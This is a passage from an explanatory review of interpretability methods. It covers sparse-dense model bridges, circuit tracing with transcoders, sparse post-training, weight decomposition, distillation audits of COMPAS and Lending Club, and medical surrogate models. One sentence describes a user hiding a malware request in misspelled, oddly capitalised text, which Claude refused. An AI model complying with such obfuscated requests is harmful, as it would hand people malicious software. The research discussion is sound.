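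These losses are much stricter than ordinary distillation, but they don't cover every way of combining the models. With four layers there are eight parts, and each could come from either model, which gives 256 combinations. Training covers only the combinations that switch from one model to the other once.

To test a bridge, Gao and colleagues chose a unit in a sparse circuit and compared its value on two prompts, the one they would give the dense model and an alternative. They then changed the dense model's state by

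change = strength × (value on the alternative prompt − value on the actual prompt) × decoder weights for that unit

with a strength between 0 and 1. (They also rescaled the decoder weights, because the two models' states differ in size.) If a unit is 2 for double quotes and −1.5 for single ones, the difference is −3.5, and at full strength the dense model's state moves by −3.5 times the unit's decoder weights.

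In the first test, the unit distinguished single from double quotes. The experimenters gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and moved the model's state towards the value for a single quote. The probability that the model would close the string with a single quote rose steeply.

The second test used another sparse model, bridged to the same dense one. In Python, a colon follows "while True" and a new line follows "return True". The chosen unit was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which all end in a colon. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model code ending in "return True" and moved its state towards the value for "while True". A colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. They interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's information about how the line should end. The dense model may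 also store that information in places the edit didn't reach, or the sparse unit may capture only part of it.

Some success was likely because the third loss trains the decoder to produce states from which the dense model can finish correctly. But that loss applies to the whole translated state, and the tests changed only one unit, so they show that a single readable unit can correspond to something that affects the dense model. They don't show that the dense model computes its quotes with the same circuit, because a change in its state can push the output the right way without using the model's normal computation. Both tests also used hand-picked units in a small model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Drori's published code can also train bridges, but the write-up reports no results from them.

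### Replacing part of the model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced only the original model's MLPs. They trained a "cross-layer transcoder", a large set of features that together imitate all the MLPs. Each feature takes the model's state at one layer as input and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimated output at layer five is therefore the sum of the contributions from the active features in layers one to five. Training minimises the squared error of these estimates plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. For the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.

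When the features replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model, the resulting "replacement model" predicted the same most likely next token as the original in about 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so the figure may differ on ordinary text.

Errors in early layers also affect later ones, so for detailed study Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy for each prompt. They add the difference between the true MLP output and its estimate back as a fixed number. If the true value is 5.0 and the features give 4.2, the correction is 0.8. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence of faithfulness, because the corrections would make even badly chosen features match.

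The corrections have no explanation. When a user hid a request for malicious software in oddly capitalised and misspelled words, Claude refused, but the method found almost nothing except corrections at those words, so it couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. The method also freezes the attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model draws on one token and not another. On a multiple-choice question, it showed that the model copied the letter of the option marked as correct, but not how the model had identified that option.

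Intervening in the original model tests whether the copy describes it accurately. Researchers inferred from the copy that Claude works out the last digit and the approximate size of 36 + 59 along separate paths. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the size path stayed mostly intact and Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but Claude answered 91. The copy correctly showed the two paths as separate, but it did not fully predict what happens within them.

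Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the corrected copy and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the copy is a better guide to single steps than to long chains of reasoning.

The copy in the four-input example was also a cross-layer transcoder, and the usual training penalty encourages the kind of shortcut it took. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the combined length of all its output vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has twice the combined length of one that writes to a single layer, while four separate single-layer features would incur about four times the penalty of one. An early feature that produces a later result directly therefore incurs a relatively small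 penalty.

The evidence for this in language models is indirect. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. When the researchers instead trained features that write only to their own layer, the counts were similar across layers. Nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2, so these counts can't show which version is more faithful.

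A transcoder also limits how many features are active but not how many connections they have. Two features that are never active together may still have a strong connection, which makes the copy's weights hard to read. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents the absence of such connections as the main advantage of sparse weights and calls the expense of training them a "terrible cost".

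### Starting from the dense model's own weights

Two later methods avoid much of this cost by starting from the finished dense model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, put a gate on every attention connection between two tokens. The gate opens with probability σ(q · k), where q is one token's query and k the other's key, and a closed gate blocks all information. The pretrained weights fit the new design unchanged, so this is a warm start. Further training then solves

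minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. While the loss is below τ, the pressure to close gates increases, and when the loss is above τ, the pressure eases. An additional distillation loss helps to keep the model's predictions close to the original's.

The sparse GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and the sparse OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. Loss rose only slightly. Both models ended within 0.01 of their target losses, which were 3.50 for GPT-2 (originally 3.48) and 2.29 for OLMo (originally 2.25). On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, nine attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits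 had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than those in the original models.

This copy shares the original's architecture and starting weights, so it is more like the original than a sparse model trained from scratch would be. But the extra training changes the weights, and a model trained to use fewer connections may learn a new way to do a task. The nine heads explain how the sparse model copies letters, but the original may use 61. The method is therefore more convincing as a way to make a readable replacement than as a way to explain the original. The MLPs also stay dense, so only attention becomes simpler.

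Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original by rewriting its weights. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist largely of zeros. The method looks for the A and B that minimise

average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the inputs h that the matrix receives, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each unit between A and B reads from a few of the matrix's inputs and writes to a few of its outputs.

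The rewritten matrix has the same input and output spaces as the old one, so an experimenter can transfer an intervention to the dense model without a learned bridge. Raising unit i by 2 changes the output by twice row i of B. Adding that vector to the dense model's output at the same point reproduces the change exactly. The remaining difference between the two matrices is the approximation error, which can be measured directly.

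For one matrix in GPT-2, the method reduced this error with a few thousand tokens of text to a level that the trained alternatives, including a transcoder, needed about a million tokens to reach. Its circuits also had fewer connections at equal accuracy. Yan and colleagues found similar advantages for single matrices in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B).

Replacing a whole model is harder because the errors accumulate. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained sparsely from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The whole process used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse training.

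This saving doesn't show that the sparse copy still works like GPT-2. The adjustment trained the copy to predict the next token rather than to match the dense model's internal states, so it could lower the loss while moving the copy away from the original. About 68% of the weights were zero, a much smaller share than in OpenAI's sparsest models, and the comparison may have a different result at that level of sparsity.

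Yan and colleagues carried one edit back to the original GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", they used one unit's inputs to decide when the edit should take effect, and chose the edit's output to favour "down" over "left". The edit worked and barely changed the predictions on seven unrelated prompts. It had fewer side effects than an edit based on a random unit, but more than an edit based directly on the model's activity for that prompt. Because they chose the output themselves, the test supports their account of when the unit is active but not their account of what it does.

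A separate copy may sometimes be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with features from a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder, trained on the model's activity. They used those neurons to trace circuits in the original model, which avoids the risk that a copy works differently. The experimenter must still work out what each neuron represents and test that interpretation with interventions.

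## Audits and medical case studies

The tests on language models in the previous section require access to a network's internal state. An outside auditor of a court's or lender's risk score often can't submit a case and see the result. The auditor may have only a file of past cases, with each person's score and what happened afterwards.

### Comparing a score with what happened

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, worked out how to audit a score from such a file. They train two additive models of the same type, on the same people and features. One is a student that learns to reproduce the score. The other learns to predict the real outcome, such as a new offence or an unpaid loan. Each model has one curve per feature, so the auditor can subtract one curve from the other:

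difference = student's curve − outcome model's curve

Where the difference is positive, the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. Suppose being under 25 adds 0.7 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) in the student and 0.4 in the outcome model. The difference is 0.3, so the score puts the odds for people under 25 about 35% higher than the outcomes support. This comparison would not work with trees, because there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another.

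The two models must use the same scale. If a score does not rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome, Tan and colleagues first transform it so that it does. They also retrain both models on many random splits of the data to get a confidence interval for each difference.

The method was checked on two scores whose contents were at least partly known. The first was a published formula for whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for one circumstance and one point each for two others. From 126,457 scored stops with 40 features, the student recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said that the score used only eight. The student gave weight to those eight and almost none to the rest,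 which included race and sex.

### The COMPAS audit

The main audit was of COMPAS, the secret commercial score for reoffending. Tan and colleagues used records of fewer than 7,000 people from Broward County, taken from data that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained through a public records request. The student and the outcome model agreed closely on the effect of prior offences, and on age between 20 and 70. They disagreed elsewhere:

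- At ages 18 and 19, the student's curve showed low risk, while the outcomes showed the highest risk of any age.
- The student gave African Americans more risk, and white people less, than the outcomes justified.
- It gave women too much risk and men too little.

Some of these groups are small. Only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20, and 19% were women. Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may reflect past discrimination against African Americans, in which case the comparison would understate the score's bias.

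ProPublica's file may lack some of the many factors that COMPAS uses, so Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing features. Suppose COMPAS uses employment history, which also helps to predict reoffending, but the file doesn't include it. The student's predicted scores will be wrong for some people, and the outcome model's predictions will tend to be wrong for the same people, so the two models' errors should be positively correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores they audited, the interval included zero or came very close to it.

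The errors could also be correlated if additive models were too simple for the task, but a random forest, which is far more flexible, reproduced COMPAS no better. Both had a typical error of about 2 points on the ten-point scale. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing the average would give an error of 2.9, so the student would account for only about half of the variation. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. Missing features are therefore the most likely explanation. The test can't detect every missing feature, though, because one that doesn't help to predict reoffending would leave the errors uncorrelated.

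The audit is good evidence that, in Broward County, COMPAS scores differed from outcomes in ways related to age, race and sex, but it can't show that COMPAS uses race. If the score depends on something related to race that is missing from the data, the student's curve for race will absorb part of that effect. Tan and colleagues include race because they want to find bias whether or not race is an input. They also give several possible reasons for each difference. For instance, COMPAS may assign low risk to 18-year-olds because it can't represent how age combines with sex or the seriousness of the charge. Choosing between these reasons would require access to the scoring model itself.

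A similar audit of Lending Club, an online lender, used loans from 2007 to 2011. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default most in 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, but the lender's score reflected this only weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may have been slow to update its score.

Auditors who can get the system itself don't need to train a student model to imitate it. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes how the newspaper Le Monde used freedom-of-information law to obtain the source code of three scoring models used by the French welfare agency CNAF. Journalists could then test which people the models were more likely to flag for investigation. Lighthouse Reports (2023) also used the city's own algorithm to investigate Rotterdam's welfare score.

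### Additive explanations of neural networks

An auditor who can query a network can check conclusions drawn from a student model against the network itself. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained additive student models on the outputs of networks, then tested whether the students' curves described the networks or only the data.

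In one test on data generated from a known formula, the student of a small, inaccurate network had curves that differed from the formula, as they should if they describe the network. Tan and colleagues then used the curves to predict where each network would go wrong, and the errors differed slightly in the predicted direction. On cases where the curves suggested that the small network was accurate, its typical error was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall. On cases where they suggested that a larger network was inaccurate, its typical error was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall.

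Another test used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Tan and colleagues trained a network on measurements that doctors had grouped into ranges, such as bands of breathing rate. The student received only the exact measurements, but its curves had steps at the boundaries of the ranges, which it could have learned only from the network.

The student models also revealed a fault in a credit model. Its predictions should have fallen as the months since a person opened their most recent account increased, but the student's curve rose. When Tan and colleagues changed only that feature in the network's inputs, the network's prediction rose for 70% of people. This confirmed the student's finding by intervention, which the COMPAS auditors had no means of doing.

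An additive student can still miss much of what a network does. On bicycle rental data, the typical error was 0.38 for the network, 0.98 for the additive student, and 0.60 for a student that also had curves for pairs of features. Curves for related features can also mislead. When the researchers raised the rental figures at certain temperatures and retrained the network, a bump appeared in the curve for temperature and also in the one for how warm it felt.

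### Can people use the curves?

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023) added a user study in the final version of this work, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. The 50 participants were doctoral students in science and technology or people with a college education who had taken a machine learning course. Each saw one explanation of the bicycle network and answered six questions about it. The first two formats in the table went to 24 people, the next two to 14 and the last two to 12.

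| Task | Additive, 5 features | Tree, depth 4 | Additive, 2 features | Tree, depth 2 | Linear, 2 features | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Described the morning and afternoon peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Calculated how a prediction would change | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | not shown | not shown | not shown | 0% |
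| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

The curves were clearly better than the trees at showing the overall pattern. Nobody who saw a tree noticed that demand peaks twice a day. Small trees and linear models were much better for exact calculations, but they were less accurate. The other differences are uncertain because the groups were small. Assuming the first 24 people were divided equally, four found the data error with the curves and one with the tree. The correct ranking of features also came partly from the additive explanation, which may have favoured the people who saw it.

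The questions mostly tested whether people could read an explanation, not whether they could tell when it was wrong about the network, as an auditor would need to.

### Students trained on medical records

In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) distilled deep networks into boosted trees, using the records of 398 children in intensive care. The models predicted whether a child would die and whether the child would have enough days free of a ventilator. The distilled trees were more accurate than boosted trees or single trees trained directly on the outcomes, and did about as well as the networks. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few patients.

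The students are not very readable either. A boosted ensemble of 100 trees of depth three can contain 700 splits. A doctor can see which features matter most overall and look at individual trees, but can't follow how the trees combine into one prediction, so the student is still a black box. Tan and colleagues also used boosted trees in some of their students, but each tree could test only one feature, so all the trees for a feature add up to a single curve, however many there are.

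Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using the US records of 50,356 patients, in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*. They built nomograms to predict death within a year of a heart transplant. A nomogram is a chart that gives points for each of a patient's measurements and converts the total into a risk. The team started from five existing models: a published risk score, logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a boosted ensemble.

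The method takes the shape of each curve from the teacher and its weight from patients' actual outcomes. To draw the curve for kidney function, for example, it sets kidney function to one value for every patient, averages the teacher's predictions, and repeats this for other values. It does the same for pairs of features. A lasso fitted to the outcomes then selects the curves and sets their weights. Unlike ordinary distillation, the method discards anything in the teacher's behaviour that doesn't help to predict deaths. The published score served as a check because its rules are known, and the curves had steps at its thresholds for kidney and liver function.

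The teacher models were trained on transplants up to 2016, and the final test used 9,255 transplants from 2020 to 2022. Between those periods, a change in how US hospitals allocate hearts altered the mix of patients. The share in intensive care before surgery rose from 29.5% to 55.1%, which made the test harder than a random split of the records. A nomogram passed if it reliably kept more than 90% of its teacher's advantage over chance, so a nomogram whose teacher had an AUC of 0.64 needed an AUC above 0.626.

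All five nomograms passed, with 9 to 30 curves each. When Pigot and colleagues reduced them to between 5 and 11 curves each, none passed. After the shapes of the remaining curves were relearned from the outcomes, two of the five passed.

The teachers were weak, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.65, and they were not needed for accuracy. Two kinds of additive model trained directly on the outcomes reached AUCs of 0.645 and 0.647, and the nomograms from the three machine-learning teachers did not differ detectably from them in AUC. All three nomograms used fewer curves than the direct model with 42, but two used more than the direct model with 22. The case for this kind of transfer is therefore strongest when a hospital already relies on a model and wants a readable replacement that behaves similarly.

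Small studies can make distillation look better than it is. *Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation Prediction in Patients with CIED* (Lan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to predict a symptomless heart-rhythm disorder in 124 patients with pacemakers, then distilled it into a formula with ten features. The paper reports that the formula kept 99.1% of the network's AUC (0.882 against 0.891) in one test group of about 25 patients, the group on which the network did best. The network's average AUC over all five groups was 0.837.

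Lan and colleagues then enrolled 35 new patients at the same hospital and followed them for six months. The formula and the network both had an AUC of 0.788. Only ten of these patients developed the disorder, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.97. Doctors can see from the formula that high blood pressure lowers the predicted risk, which they might question and which Lan and colleagues call unexpected.

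*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* describes trees with at most eight leaves that approximate a model of how much each heart-failure patient would benefit from a drug. Even outcome data can't show whether that model is right about a particular patient, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A tree could therefore match the model closely while both were wrong about that patient.

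### After deployment

None of these medical studies followed a student model in clinical use. Most of the students were tested only on stored records, as was the heart-failure network that started from cardiologists' rules. Lan and colleagues came closest to a test in practice, with 35 new patients, but they did not examine whether the formula improved care. COMPAS and Lending Club's score were in real use, but the students were used only to describe those scores, not to make decisions.

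Interpretable student models are also rare in medical research. The review *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found that only five of 305 studies used simplified or surrogate models, mostly as concepts or early prototypes. Expert review can improve readable models before use. The paper *Human-AI co-design refines clinical prediction models* describes HACHI, a system in which AI develops readable models from clinical notes and clinicians give repeated feedback. The feedback refined the models' concepts and exposed problems in the data, but HACHI still needs prospective testing before clinical use.

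### Audits with a known answer

Auditors of real systems usually have no record of the system's true reasoning to check the student model against. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by building clinical models with known relationships or flaws and asking language models to audit them.

*Computation, not weight access* (2026) planted relationships in the data used to train neural networks. In one such relationship, the effect of a laboratory value changed above a threshold. The auditor, usually GPT-6 Astra, wrote a readable surrogate for each network. A relationship counted as recovered if its effect in the surrogate had the right sign and was at least half as strong as in the network. For example, if the threshold changed the network's log-odds by 1.0, the surrogate had to show a change of at least 0.5. The effect has to be measured in the network because a network may not learn everything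 in its data. The study also included networks without the planted relationships, to count false alarms.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) compared a language model with a human analyst on 32 models, 24 of which contained a planted flaw. The language model could only query the models it audited. Its surrogate formulas differed from the audited models by 0.126 in log-odds on average, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's, and by one measure they were closer for 28 of the 32 models. But they typically had 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. A doctor would struggle to find a flaw by reading a formula that long, even though it may predict the model's answers well.
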